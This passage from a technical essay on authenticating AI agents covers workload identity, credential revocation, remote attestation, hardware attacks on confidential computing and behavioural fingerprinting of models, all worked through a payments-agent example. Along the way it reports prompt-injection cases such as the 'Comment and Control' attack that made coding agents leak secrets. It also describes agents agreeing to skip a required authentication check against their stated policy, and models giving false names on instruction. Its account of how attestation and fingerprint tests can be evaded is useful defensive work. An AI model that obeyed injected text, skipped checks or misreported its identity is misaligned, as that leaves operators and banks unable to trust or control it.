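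The August 2026 version also prevents an easier attack. It moves the proof to where a request normally carries a bearer token, and a request may contain only one such entry. It also forbids the recipient from using a bearer token in the same request to decide who is calling, since that would make the request only as secure as its weakest credential. Any service that is replacing old credentials faces the same danger. If the bank accepts signed requests but still accepts the firm's old API key, a thief can use that key instead.

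The choice of method depends on where the request is going. At the IETF meeting in July 2026, Brian Campbell, who co-wrote both AIMS and the proof-token draft, suggested WIMSE for requests inside the trust domain and OAuth for those that leave it. On that view, the payments agent would use a proof token with the firm's own purchase-order database and a DPoP-protected access token with the bank. For an €8,000 payment, the agent should also sign the request body.

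The bank must also decide whether to trust the firm's issuer. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026) proposes that a service establish that trust once, using the issuer's published keys, after which new agents would need no separate registration. Some services already accept credentials from a customer's own identity system, an arrangement called workload identity federation. The minutes of a June meeting, *WIMSE Interim* (IETF, 2026), link to guides on it from OpenAI, Anthropic and Snowflake. Relying on the firm's issuer is convenient, but anyone who takes it over could create an agent that the bank would accept. The bank should therefore limit which of the firm's identifiers can request payments.

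### Renewing and revoking

SPIRE's identity documents last one hour by default, according to *Workload Identity*, a page by SecureW2, which sells certificate services. The helper gets a replacement before the old one expires, so the payments agent can keep working without anyone changing a password. Under AIMS, renewal is also a chance to check the agent and its machine again.

Campbell and Schwenkschuster recommend a separate key for each identity token and forbid using a key after its token expires. Under these rules, a thief who copies a private key can use it for at most an hour at SPIRE's default setting. However, an intruder who is still on the machine can wait and copy the next key.

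Revocation is harder. Suppose the firm discovers at 10:05 that someone has compromised the payments agent, whose certificate is valid until 10:50. Deleting the registration entry prevents the next renewal, but a bank that checks only the certificate will accept it for another 45 minutes. Kasselman and colleagues present short lifetimes as an alternative to explicit revocation. That is reasonable for an agent that looks up delivery dates, but 45 minutes is a long time for one that can make payments.

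AIMS therefore describes how services can receive warnings through the Shared Signals Framework, an OpenID Foundation standard for passing on security events. A warning might follow a person's report or an alarm about the agent's behaviour. Once the bank receives it, it must stop using cached decisions and tokens that are no longer valid.

Deleting the agent's registration entry doesn't cancel its access token, which has its own expiry time. The bank can check some tokens without contacting anyone, which is fast but won't reveal a recent cancellation. It can instead ask the authorization server whether the token is still active (introspection). An €8,000 payment justifies the extra query, so the bank should make it every time.

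### Keeping credentials away from the model

Under AIMS, the language model must not have access to the agent's credentials or any others its tools need. The model can request a payment of €8,000 to a supplier, and the harness then adds the token and signature. Neither the key nor the token appears in the text the model reads, so an instruction hidden in an invoice cannot make the model reveal them.

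The firm has to apply this rule to the agent's tools as well. If the payments agent has tools that read files or run commands, and those tools can open the file containing its key, the model can use them to read the key. Ganesan describes a 2026 attack called "Comment and Control", in which the crafted title of a proposed code change hijacked several coding agents and made them leak secrets from their working environment. Running the key-holding software under a different user account, or in a separate device or enclave, prevents the agent's tools from reading the key.

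Even then, a misled model can request the payment tool, and the harness will sign the request as usual. So the firm still needs to limit what the harness will sign.

### Checks before issuance

AIMS lets an issuer examine more than the machine and the process. Kasselman and colleagues give examples that include reports from protected hardware, measurements of the software, records of where the software came from, and statements by its operator. The issuer can use the results to decide whether to give the agent a credential, what to put in it and how long it should last.

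One signal may be enough for a low-risk agent, while "higher-risk deployments may require multiple independent signals" before the issuer grants or renews a credential. This is the closest AIMS comes to multi-factor authentication, and it is fairly weak because the draft doesn't define "higher-risk", set a number of signals or require any particular kind of evidence. Two firms could both follow the draft even if one checked only a cloud account and the other also required a hardware report.

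It also moves the decision from the bank to the issuer. The bank receives one credential and normally can't tell how many checks came before it. AIMS lets the issuer include evidence from those checks in the credential but doesn't require it. A bank that wants two factors should therefore specify which evidence the credential must contain and how old that evidence may be, because otherwise it is relying on the firm's assurance that both were checked.

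### Objections to treating agents as workloads

The case for AIMS is that an agent, however unusual its behaviour, is software running on a machine, and organisations have been identifying such software for years. Paul Carleton told the June meeting that how to authenticate agents came up in every conversation with large companies about MCP, and that the draft offered common ground. Most people who spoke about it in June and July supported the work.

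Some doubted the definition. One participant in July opposed adopting the draft at that stage because, according to the minutes, it "conflates definition", and another asked whether it could separate agents from workloads. A third did not believe that all agents were workloads, and asked whether a program with only a client name and a secret would count. This matters because many agents run as ordinary programs on an employee's laptop, under the employee's own account, and checking that account cannot distinguish the agent from anything else the employee runs.

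Yaron Sheffer, who supported the work, complained in June that the draft felt "more like shopping list of standards". He wanted it to clarify when WIMSE is sufficient and when a system also needs OAuth. The July text still offers several ways to authenticate without requiring any single combination, so two products that follow it may not work together.

An agent is less predictable than other workloads. IDPro's *Assembly Required*, which defends the AIMS approach, acknowledges that an agent decides which tools to call while it is running and that one task often crosses several organisations.

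### What a valid key leaves open

If an administrator rewrites the payments agent's system prompt, SPIRE still renews the agent's credential, because the machine, user account and file path have not changed. Adding the hash of the packaged harness to the registration entry would detect changes to the packaged code, but not to a prompt stored elsewhere.

Every method in the table above will also accept a request from a misled agent, because the agent still has its genuine key. The signature may at least help the firm trace the payment afterwards.

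A valid signature also doesn't show that there is only one agent. SPIRE gives the private key to the harness, so an intruder who copies the running process also gets the key. Kasselman and colleagues suggest hardware protection for keys but don't require it, so a bank cannot assume that a key is in hardware just because the agent follows AIMS.

Copies can also share a key without any attack. If the firm starts twenty payments agents that match one registration entry, SPIRE gives them all the same identifier, and those on the same machine get the same stored certificate and key. In November 2025 an IETF participant argued that credentials should show which instance of a workload is calling. Without that information, the bank cannot block one faulty copy while still accepting requests from the other nineteen.

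The problem is worse when an agent starts sub-agents to do parts of its work. Karthik Rampalli told the July meeting that sub-agents often use their parent agent's credentials, so every request appears to come from the parent. Proof of possession doesn't prevent this if the parent signs whatever its sub-agents submit. The firm should give each sub-agent its own identifier and key, at least when the sub-agent can make payments, so that the bank can tell them apart and the firm can revoke one without stopping the rest.

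## Checking that the agent's software has not been altered

To detect a rewritten system prompt, the bank needs evidence about the payments agent's software as well as its key. In remote attestation, a protected part of the agent's machine measures the software and signs a report of the results. Someone who knows the approved measurements then checks the report against them.

### Attester, verifier and relying party

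*RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, describes the IETF's architecture for remote attestation. Its main roles are the attester, the verifier and the relying party. In the payments example, the attester is the machine that runs the agent, and it produces evidence about its own state. The verifier appraises that evidence. The relying party is the bank, which uses the verifier's result to decide whether to pay. The bank can also run the verifier itself.

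The verifier needs reference values, which are the approved measurements. The firm would supply the value for its prompt, and the hardware manufacturer would supply the value for its firmware. The verifier also needs an endorsement, usually a manufacturer's certificate, to confirm that the key used to sign the evidence belongs to genuine hardware.

Inside the attester, an "attesting environment" measures the agent's software and signs the evidence. Birkholz and colleagues require this environment to be isolated enough that the software it measures can't forge evidence about itself. Many machines measure their software in layers. Code in read-only memory measures the bootloader before starting it, the bootloader measures the operating system's kernel, and the kernel can then measure an application such as the harness. If an attacker controls one layer, the measurements of every layer above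 it can't be trusted.

### One exchange

Suppose the payments agent asks to pay €8,000 and the bank, acting as its own verifier, wants a report first.

1. Nonce: the bank sends a fresh, unpredictable one to the agent's machine.
2. Measurements: the attesting environment gathers hashes of the firmware, the harness, the system prompt and whatever else the bank and the firm have agreed on.
3. Signed report: it combines the measurements with the nonce and a hash of the agent's public key, and signs them with an attestation key that the agent's software can't read.
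4. Comparison: the bank checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates, checks the nonce, and compares each measurement with its reference value.
5. Result: the bank applies its own policy. It might let an agent with an outdated harness look up a balance but not make a payment.

Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, ran a small version of this exchange on an emulated Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that stores and signs measurements. One of the TPM's registers held a stand-in for the model's measurement, and the signed data included the nonce and a hash of the agent's recorded action. The checking program accepted the good state. When Sokolov changed the stand-in, the program rejected the report because the register no longer matched its reference value, although the signature was still valid. It also rejected an old report replayed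 against a new nonce, and a genuine report with a false record of the action attached. Everything ran in software on one workstation, and the program didn't check a manufacturer's endorsement, so the experiment tests the protocol but not the hardware.

The nonce shows that the signature is recent, but not that the measurements are. A machine can measure its software when it starts and sign those values a month later with a new nonce. Birkholz and colleagues make the signer responsible for ensuring that old values are still true. The bank should therefore ask when the machine took each measurement as well as when it signed it.

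The agent could instead send its evidence to an outside verifier and show the signed result to any relying party, which RFC 9334 calls the passport model. This would suit a firm that deals with ten banks. The firm would also not have to tell each bank exactly which firmware it runs, which could help an attacker. But the agent can reuse the result after its software has changed. For an €8,000 payment, the bank should insist on a report that contains a nonce the bank supplied.

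RFC 9334 defines no message formats, so two products can both follow it and still be unable to read each other's reports. According to Sokolov, a format for the attester's claims, the Entity Attestation Token, became a proposed standard in 2025, but the formats for verifiers' results were still drafts in July 2026.

The harness or other ordinary software should run the exchange, and the language model should have no control over it. Kurtz and Krawiecka describe an evaluation in which two agents were supposed to authenticate each other but agreed to skip one of the two checks, against their stated policy. The researchers who ran it thought the models had treated the policy as negotiable.

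### Tying the report to the agent's key and connection

A nonce doesn't prevent a relay attack. A thief who runs an altered copy of the agent on another computer can forward the bank's nonce to the firm's unaltered machine and pass that machine's genuine report back to the bank, if the machine answers requests from strangers.

The usual defence against a relayed report is to put a hash of the agent's public key in the report and require the matching private key to sign the payment. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar defence in Omega, a platform for running agents on protected cloud hardware. Omega creates a new key pair inside the protected machine and puts a hash of the public key in the report beside the user's nonce. A thief who relays the report doesn't have the private key, so they can't read or continue the conversation. The defence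 can fail if the firm made the key elsewhere and copied it in from a file, because the thief may have the same file.

A report can also identify the connection. In TLS 1.3, the current version of TLS, each side sends a one-time public value called a key share, and both sides derive the encryption keys from the two shares. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) presents a system called TLSLatch, which adds to a server's report the value

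b = H(Encode(server-role tag, group, Y)).

Here Y is the server's key share, "group" is the mathematical setting the two sides agreed on, and H is a hash function. The client computes b from its own connection, so a report made for any other connection contains the wrong value. In the payments example, the agent is the client, so the bank would need the same binding for the agent's key share.

Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven earlier ways of binding a report to a TLS connection, and none prevented relay attacks, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). A client could verify a legitimate server and still encrypt its data to a malicious machine. The weakness affected Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp and Edgeless Systems' product Contrast. SC Media attributes it to the protocol's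 focus on which software is running rather than where it is running. TLSLatch attests only a share that comes from an active connection on the same machine, but it relies on that machine's approved kernel to keep the secret half of the share on the machine. An attacker who has broken the hardware protection on another machine might still get a good report from it.

The bank should therefore also check which machine it is dealing with. *PRA-TLS* (2026), a design for attesting client applications, tests whether the report comes from the application's own machine. Two protected components each derive a secret key from the hardware, and the keys match only if both components are on the same machine. One component encrypts the nonce for the report, and the other must recover it with its own key. More simply, the firm can register its payment machines with the bank, as it registers the agent's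 key. Birkholz and colleagues describe this option, in which the verifier trusts particular devices instead of every device a manufacturer vouches for.

### What to measure, and what each hash misses

A report covers only what somebody chose to measure. For the payments agent, the candidates are as follows.

| Part | What a matching hash establishes | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware and boot software | The machine started with approved code | A flaw in the approved code |
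| Container (the harness packaged with its libraries) | The package is the approved one | Code that the container downloads after it starts |
| Harness | The program that runs the loop is unaltered | Settings that somebody supplies when it starts |
| Tools | Local tool code and descriptions are unaltered | Changes on the server behind a remote tool |
| System prompt | The standing instructions are word for word the approved ones | Other text that the harness puts beside them |
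| Adapters (small files of extra weights that adjust a model) | The approved adjustment is in place | An adapter that the harness loads later |
| Weights | The model file is the approved one | A backdoor that was there at approval |
| Memory | Little, because the contents change in normal work | An instruction planted in an earlier conversation |
| Invoices, e-mails and web pages | At most, which text the agent read | Whether the text contains an attack |

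Tools are harder to check because many agents pick them up while running. Kurtz and Krawiecka suggest fixing the set of tools when a session starts, so that one report can cover all of them and the bank can rule out any others. They offer this as a speculative extension and note that tools that are harmless separately may still be dangerous together. For example, the agent could leak contracts by reading them with one approved tool and e-mailing them with another.

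Cryptography can protect an agent's memory against tampering from outside. Omega encrypts each entry and numbers it with a counter that only rises, which makes it possible to detect when a cloud provider alters an entry or restores an old copy. But if a poisoned invoice causes the agent to write a false note about a supplier, Omega will protect that note too.

When a conventional program's code fully determines what it will do, checking the code amounts to checking its behaviour. Kurtz and Krawiecka point out that this doesn't hold for agents, because their actions depend on reasoning that nobody can specify when the software is measured. For example, an agent on a fully verified machine may still pay the wrong supplier.

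### One changed word

Suppose the payments agent's approved system prompt contains the sentence "Hold any invoice that does not match a purchase order." Somebody with access to the settings page changes "Hold" to "Pay".

When the agent next starts, the kernel measures the harness, and the harness then hashes the prompt before using it. Under SHA-256, a common hash function, the changed prompt produces an entirely different string of 64 characters. The harness sends this hash to the TPM, which doesn't simply store it. The TPM combines it with what the register already holds:

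new register value = H(old register value, followed by the new measurement).

Until the machine restarts, software can only add to this chain. An intruder can't restore the register's approved value, because they would need to find a measurement that hashes to it.

The bank sends its nonce and receives the signed register value and a log of the measurements that went into it. It recomputes the chain from the log to confirm that the log is complete, then compares each entry with its reference value. The firmware and the harness match, but the prompt doesn't. The bank refuses the payment and tells the firm which entry failed. Because the bank has never seen the prompt, a person at the firm has to compare the two versions and find the word that differs.

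Correcting a comma would have caused the same refusal, because trivial and dangerous edits both change the hash. If the harness inserts today's date into the prompt, the hash will change every day and the check will fail, so the firm should hash the fixed text and record the date separately.

The timing of the measurement matters even more. If the harness measures the prompt at start-up but fetches it again from the settings page for each invoice, somebody can edit the prompt after start-up and the register will still hold the measurement of the old text. The harness should either load the prompt once and ignore later edits or measure the exact text each time it calls the model. Neither method detects an attacker who leaves the prompt alone and writes "this invoice already matches its purchase order" in the invoice, because every measurement will still match.

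### Ways of producing the evidence

| Means | Where the evidence comes from | What can defeat it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hashes that the harness computes | The agent's own process | An intruder in that process, who can report the approved values | Negligible for small files |
| TPM | A chip that signs what other software sends it | False measurements, or a change after measuring | Roughly 0.3 to 0.55 seconds per report |
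| Confidential virtual machine and GPU | The processors themselves | Hardware flaws, physical access, or a change inside the machine after measuring | About 25 seconds at first in Omega, then about 0.2 |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A calculation that anyone can check | False inputs, and anything outside the proved program | 15 to 40 seconds per step in BAID |

Hashes that the harness computes about itself are still useful for catching mistakes, such as an employee editing the live prompt instead of the test version, but they shouldn't count as an authentication factor. Sokolov compares this kind of self-report to a logbook written by an aircraft's crew, and hardware evidence to a sealed flight recorder.

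A TPM doesn't collect measurements itself or isolate running programs, so the measurements it stores are good evidence of how a machine started but weaker evidence of what is running hours later.

#### Measuring the whole agent

A confidential virtual machine gives stronger protection against the owner of the hardware. The processor isolates the virtual machine's memory from the cloud provider's software, usually encrypts it, and signs a report on how the machine started. Ordinary confidential virtual machines do not extend this protection to the graphics processor (GPU), where the model normally runs. Omega adds a confidential GPU, checks the GPU's own report, and encrypts the traffic between the virtual machine and the GPU.

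Omega runs many agents in one virtual machine because a separate machine for each agent took about 18 seconds to start. A small monitor has the highest level of privilege, the platform software has the next, and the agents have the lowest, so a compromised agent should be unable to reach the software that measures it. The measurements cover the monitor, GPU, platform, agent code, model and adapters, and the rules on which tools the agent may call. Omega saves time by taking one measurement of each part that rarely changes and reusing it. For each request, it measures only the input, the user's rules and the output.

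In tests on AMD processors and an Nvidia H100 GPU, attesting the platform took 8.3 seconds, the model 15.6 seconds and the agent 1.6 seconds. Attesting the input and output added about 0.2 seconds. Excluding measurement time, each agent turn took 7% longer on average than in ordinary virtual machines and 36% longer than in containers. These delays would be minor for a payments agent that runs all day.

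Bodea and colleagues also used a program for checking security protocols to prove that if a user accepts Omega's report, a genuine Omega system produced the result. The proof assumes that the hardware's reports are trustworthy. The prototype lacked the separation of privilege levels and the measured start-up on which the design depends. A separate measurement suggests that switching between privilege levels would add at most 0.03% to the running time. Nobody has yet shown that the complete system resists an intruder.

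Omega measures its rules on tool calls, so a bank could use the report to confirm that a spending limit was in force. In tests of five kinds of attack, malicious instructions succeeded in 90% to 100% of attempts without rules and in none with them, although for one kind the rule was only to ask the user for confirmation. Bodea and colleagues wrote the rules with those attacks in mind, so the tests give little evidence of how well rules would work against attacks that nobody anticipated.

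#### Measuring only the guardrail

Some firms won't let outsiders examine their agent. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes measuring only the guardrail, a public program that screens what the agent receives and produces. The guardrail starts inside an enclave, a protected area of an Amazon server, and the hardware measures it. The firm then loads its private agent, which the hardware does not measure. Each signed report contains the guardrail's measurement and a hash of the user's input and the agent's response.

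The checks caught all 10 changes that Jin and colleagues made to the guardrail's code, all 100 to the report and all 100 to the response. Running in the enclave made the guardrail and the agent's responses 25% to 38% slower, and producing a report took another tenth of a second. The server cost 18.5 times as much as a small ordinary one ($0.192 an hour against $0.0104), but still less than $5 a day.

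This design wouldn't detect the change from "Hold" to "Pay", because the prompt is part of the agent, which isn't measured. It also can't improve a poor guardrail, and the content-safety guardrail in the tests caught only 54% of unsafe material. A dishonest firm can study the public code for ways around it, or load an agent that runs commands inside the enclave and bypasses the guardrail. Jin and colleagues suggest preventing the bypass by restricting the private part to text that can't execute. They warn against presenting the method as proof of safety. The method would be most useful to the bank with a very simple guardrail, such as one that blocks any payment above €10,000.

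#### Proving execution without trusted hardware

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a particular program ran correctly without revealing its private data. The person checking it doesn't have to trust the machine that ran the program or the company that made the chip. *Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called BAID that uses such proofs. The agent's identifier contains a cryptographic commitment to its program and a hash of its configuration, both recorded on a blockchain. The agent first proves that its operator's face matches a stored template, then that its configuration matches the recorded hash, and then that each step of its work followed the committed program. Each proof also verifies the one before it, so nobody can drop or reorder steps.

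On an Apple M1 computer, the face check took 15 seconds to prove, the configuration check 31 seconds and each of three working steps 38 to 40 seconds. The whole sequence took about 163 seconds. Verifying a proof took 14 to 93 milliseconds, so the agent does nearly all the computation. A firm could perhaps wait three minutes before paying an invoice, but an agent that takes thirty steps would need about twenty minutes.

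The proofs don't cover the language model's computation, which runs on a vendor's server. BAID instead uses a technique called zkTLS to prove that a reply came from that server, so the proof will succeed even if the vendor changes the model. An intruder who can't forge a proof can still run the approved program unaltered and give it a false invoice.

### False reports and physical attacks

Moving the attesting environment into hardware is the standard defence against a host that reports falsely, but the hardware has flaws too. XCA's *Mior* (2026) is a software-only attack on AMD's confidential virtual machines. A malicious host interferes with the processor's start-up so that important memory protections never take effect. The host can then read and change protected memory or forge valid reports. *SKYFALL* lets privileged software on AMD processors read data from confidential virtual machines,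 which could include an agent's keys.

Once a manufacturer has fixed such a flaw, the bank can require the fixed version, because hardware reports include the machine's security level. Until then, a valid signature from an affected processor is weak evidence if the bank distrusts whoever runs the host. The bank therefore has less reason to trust a report from a payments agent on a server rented from an unknown provider than an identical-looking report from one on the firm's own server.

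Physical attacks are harder to fix. In 2025, researchers disclosed two attacks, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, that place a device between a server and its memory modules. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) explains that such attacks expose protected memory and, on Intel's systems, let the attacker extract the attestation key and forge reports. Current server processors encrypt the same data at the same address into the same ciphertext, and changing this would require new hardware. The latest attack, described in *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026), uses a small, cheap device to block writes to memory, so that the processor reads old data as if it were new. It affects confidential machines on Intel and AMD processors, and on Intel's it lets the attacker forge reports.

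All of these physical attacks require access to the server, so Sakurai proposes a way to prove who manages it. Each processor has a unique number. The organisation that runs the data centre signs a certificate for that number, and the verifier checks that the number in the certificate matches the one in the attestation report. An attacker who steals the key from a server at home can still forge a report, but the manufacturer's certificate ties that key to the server's number, and the organisation has not signed a certificate for that number. The check added about 5 milliseconds in tests on Intel systems. The organisation can also revoke a certificate without waiting for the manufacturer.

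Similar schemes already exist. AMD offers registered cloud providers a key that identifies them, and Intel has a certificate of ownership that works only with Intel's systems. Other designs add a TPM, which has its own weaknesses and causes the delay of 0.3 to 0.55 seconds in the table above. None of these schemes protects against an attacker who can enter the trusted data centre, such as a corrupt technician. An operator's name that a bank recognises is probably more useful to it than another signature from the processor.

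### Changes after the check

Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge that the agent's software can always change just after it sends a good report. Even Omega assumes that a component which has passed its check will keep behaving according to its measurement, and does not defend against a later compromise.

The firm can narrow the gap by having the protected platform refuse new code, tools and prompts once the measurements are complete. The agent would then have to restart and be measured again before any change took effect. The bank can ask for a new report with each large payment instead of once a day. It should also require the report to cover a hash of the payment instruction, as Sokolov's experiment did with the recorded action, so that nobody can attach a good report to a different payment.

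### Routine updates

Most mismatches will probably come from ordinary maintenance. If the firm updates the harness on Tuesday and the bank still has Monday's reference value, the bank will turn away a genuine agent. After a few such incidents, the staff might switch the check off.

RFC 9334 allows a verifier to accept any value in an approved set. The firm can therefore send the bank the new hash before an update, keep both versions working during the update, and then withdraw the old hash so that an attacker cannot reinstall an old harness with known flaws and still pass. Approved firmware values need to be updated in the same way, but the cloud provider may update firmware without telling the firm, so the bank would have to get those values from the provider or the manufacturer. *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts* lists a 2026 draft for a common format, the Concise Reference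 Integrity Manifest, in which suppliers could send endorsements and reference values to verifiers.

The more serious risk is that the person who changes the prompt also approves its hash. The administrator who replaced "Hold" with "Pay" could send the bank a new reference value, and the altered agent would pass every check. The firm should require a second person to approve new values, through an account the administrator can't use. The bank can refuse any new value that both people haven't signed, even though it can't judge whether the new prompt is sensible.

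### Models behind an API

A firm that reaches its model through a vendor's programming interface (API) can't measure the weights itself. Omega could measure its models because it ran openly available ones on its own hardware. In Proof-of-Guardrail's tests, the agent called GPT-5.1 over the internet, so the report could cover only the code that made the call. Jin and colleagues note that this code can check the vendor's certificate to confirm it has reached the real service, but whoever relies on the report still has to decide whether to trust the vendor.

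The vendor could attest its own servers and tie each attestation report to the reply the vendor sends, so that the firm could pass the evidence to the bank. The bank would then need a reference value for the model's weights from the vendor, which would let it detect a swapped model without seeing the weights themselves. Without such a report, the remaining option is to check the model by testing its behaviour.

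## Testing which model is behind the agent

When a firm rents a particular model, the vendor or a reseller could serve a cheaper one under the same name. Asking the model what it is won't reliably reveal the swap. In *CAPTA*, Yan, Huang and Duan (2026) asked 25 models ten times each, and only 20 of the 250 answers were exactly right, while all ten from DeepSeek-V4-Flash were "gpt-4o-mini".

Behavioural fingerprinting instead identifies a model by what it does. During enrolment, the tester repeatedly runs a model whose identity is certain and records how it behaves. During comparison, the tester observes the model in question under similar conditions and works out which record it matches best. The method depends on honest enrolment, because if the vendor had already swapped the model by then, later tests would confirm the wrong one.

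### Kinds of test

A tester can test an agent actively, by choosing what it has to do, or passively, by only watching what it does anyway. The manufacturing firm can run active tests on its vendor's model whenever it likes, because it controls the harness. The bank normally sees only payment requests, so it has to test passively unless it adds questions to its login.

Tests also differ in the answers they allow. A closed-set test assumes that the model is one of those enrolled and picks the closest match. An open-set test can also return "unknown". Authentication needs an open-set test because a thief can use any model, including one released last week. A closed-set test would identify that model as one of the enrolled models, possibly the one the bank expects. The highest accuracy figures come from closed-set tests, so they are a poor guide to how often an impostor would get through.

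### LIDAR's three coding tasks

*Who Is Behind the Harness?* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes LIDAR, an active test for coding agents. The tester runs the harness on a local machine and connects it to the vendor's model. The vendor can change which model answers or alter its messages, but cannot tamper with the tester's files or records.

The agent receives three small tasks, each in two versions:

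- In VERIFY, it repairs a function that mishandles text made up only of spaces. One version leaves the agent to decide whether to test the repair, and the other tells it to run the tests.
- In RECOVER, it runs some tests and then repairs a function that recognises even numbers. In one version, the first test run fails with a temporary error that is safe to retry.
- In RESOLVE, it changes how a program tidies up user names, which includes converting them to lower case. In one version, a test supplied with the program contradicts the instructions by requiring capitals to stay.

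Models can take different steps to produce a correct repair. In one round of VERIFY without the instruction to test, DeepSeek V4-Pro read the file, edited it and replied. Kimi K2.7 read the file again after editing it. MiniMax M3 also looked up where else the program used the function, and ran the tests.

LIDAR treats the six runs as one sample and converts it into 272 numbers. Of these, 144 record details of individual runs, such as whether the agent ran a test after its last edit. The other 128 are averages and standard deviations across the six runs. LIDAR ignores response times and any model names. It keeps the results of both versions of a task, not just the difference between them, because an agent that always tests its work and one that never does would both show a difference of zero.

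Enrolment takes 15 samples per model, or 90 runs. Each sample becomes a reference point, which LIDAR moves three quarters of the way towards the model's average so that one odd sample has less influence. It then scores a new sample against each enrolled model:

score = log [ (1/n) × Σ exp(−dᵢ² / 2t) ].

Here n is the number of reference points, dᵢ is the distance from the new sample to reference point i, and t, set to 4, controls how quickly the score falls with distance. The distance gives less weight to features that vary a lot between runs of the same model, and accounts for features that tend to rise and fall together.

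The model with the highest score becomes the candidate. A separate detector then decides whether to accept it, based on how close the match is and how far it leads the runner-up. If the detector accepts the candidate, the result either supports or contradicts the vendor's claim. If the detector rejects it, the verdict is "unknown".

Wang and colleagues tested 24 models from eight families in three harnesses. For the open-set test they enrolled 16 models, used four others to develop the detector, and kept the last four for the final test.

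| Harness | Closed set: correct model named | Open set: enrolled model accepted under its own name | Open set: unenrolled model wrongly accepted | Open set: balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 91.39% | 75.83% | 15.00% | 80.42% |
| OpenHands | 98.89% | 70.83% | 11.67% | 79.58% |
| mini-swe-agent | 96.30% | 72.96% | 12.33% | 80.32% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of how often the test accepts an enrolled model under its own name and how often it rejects an unenrolled one. At 80%, the test would fail an honest vendor between 24% and 29% of the time and give an unenrolled model an enrolled name 12% to 15% of the time, though not always the name the vendor had claimed. The unenrolled models all came from families that were already enrolled, which makes this a fairly hard test. A different split of the calibration data cut wrong acceptances to 2.5%, but then only 58.75% of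 samples from enrolled models passed.

With error rates like these, it makes sense to rerun a failed test and to confront the vendor if the failures continue. Neither the firm nor the bank should block an €8,000 payment because of a single failure.

The vendor might also cheat by recognising the test tasks and sending only those to the genuine model. Wang and colleagues say their experiments don't show that their method resists this. They did try instructing six models to hide their names, and accuracy stayed at 100% in OpenCode and fell from 97.22% to 91.67% in mini-swe-agent.

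LIDAR's tasks would not suit a payments agent, which doesn't write code. The firm could devise similar ones, such as processing an invoice whose total contradicts the purchase order, but it would have to enrol the models and measure the error rates again.

### Watching agents browse

In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) had 14 models look up facts on Wikipedia and shop on Amazon while a script in the web pages passively recorded clicks, scrolling, key presses and the pauses between them. They then used a classifier to predict which model was behind each session.

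The classifier's average F1 score over all 14 models was between 73% and 79%, depending on the tasks. F1 combines how many of a model's sessions the classifier finds with how often it is right when it names that model. The headline score of 96% was for the most recognisable model, Seed-2.0-Lite, on one set of tasks, and the lowest score for any model was 45%. Random guessing would score about 7%.

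These figures apply only within one harness. In a test with six models and a second harness, the classifier scored 80% to 83% when trained on the harness in use, but 10% to 21% when trained only on the other one. Guessing would give about 17%. Training on both harnesses raised the score to 74% to 81%. The fingerprint is therefore specific to a combination of model and harness.

Other changes also lower the classifier's score. A classifier trained on one set of Wikipedia tasks scored 41% to 50% on another, and less than 30% when it was trained on Wikipedia and tested on Amazon or the reverse. In a test with four models, rewriting the task prompt lowered the score from 92% to 44% until the researchers retrained the classifier. If the firm rewrites its payments agent's prompt, the bank could easily conclude that the agent is running a different model. The firm would have to enrol the agent again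 after such an update, just as it has to send the bank a new hash.

A bigger problem for the bank is the amount of evidence the classifier needs. Its average score was 27% after ten recorded events, 56% after 50 and 72% after 100, and a request to pay an invoice may be a single event. Passive fingerprinting could work for a website that an agent explores for several minutes, but it is of little use to a bank that receives one instruction at a time.

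Detection of unknown models was weak. Lugoloobi and colleagues left each model out of enrolment in turn and measured how well the classifier could separate its sessions from those of enrolled models. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Most models scored above 0.6, and GPT-5.4 scored highest, at 0.84. Seed-2.0-Lite, the easiest model to identify when enrolled, scored below 0.5 on three of the four sets of tasks when left out. On those three sets, the classifier tended to rate Seed-2.0-Lite's sessions as more familiar than those of enrolled models.

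### Recognising the harness first

Harnesses, the software around a model, seem easier to recognise than the models themselves. In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) combined details of the network connection with behaviour on the page, and told six web agents apart from one another, from people and from conventional crawlers with 100% accuracy. Three of the agents, AutoGen, Browser Use and Skyvern, ran on the same model, GPT-5.4-mini, so the differences between them must have come from their harnesses. The test used one purpose-built website, and accuracy would probably be lower on the open web.

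A tester could therefore identify the harness first and then compare the model only with records from that harness. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) tested these steps separately in *Say Shibboleth*, using decoy servers that AI agents had been told to attack. They correctly identified which of four harnesses an agent was using in 92% of runs, from clues such as how long the harness waited for a slow reply and whether it masked passwords before the model could read them.

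Pasquini and colleagues report identifying the model with 90% to 92% accuracy among 15 candidates, but most of that comes from agents naming themselves. The decoys required a model name before releasing anything valuable, and rejected placeholders and the names of retired models. This worked much better than just asking, as Yan and colleagues had done. The decoys also made the agents write short texts, such as a risk assessment. From these texts alone, Pasquini and colleagues named the right model in 41% to 51% of runs on a harness they had left out of enrolment, compared with the 7% expected from guessing. Writing style therefore seems to identify a model more reliably than clicks and pauses do when the harness changes.

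Writing style also identified models almost as accurately when agents lied about their names. Pasquini and colleagues told six models to give a false name, and the agents did so in 92% of runs. Accuracy fell from 95% to 8% using declared names, but only from 81% to 77% using writing style. The enrolment data covered every model and harness in the experiment, which made the task easier. A bank could collect similar evidence by requiring a written reason for each payment.

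### Do varying outputs rule out behaviour?

Otsuka and colleagues reject behaviour as a sign of identity because an agent's actions vary. Yan and colleagues provide the best evidence against this argument with CAPTA, a test made up of multiple-choice questions with no right answer. One question is "Choose one African animal." In 20 attempts each, GPT-5.6-Luna always chose the giraffe and Kimi-K2.6 always chose the lion. Claude-Sonnet-5 chose the elephant 18 times and the giraffe twice, while Gemini-3.7-Flash chose the zebra 17 times and the lion three times.

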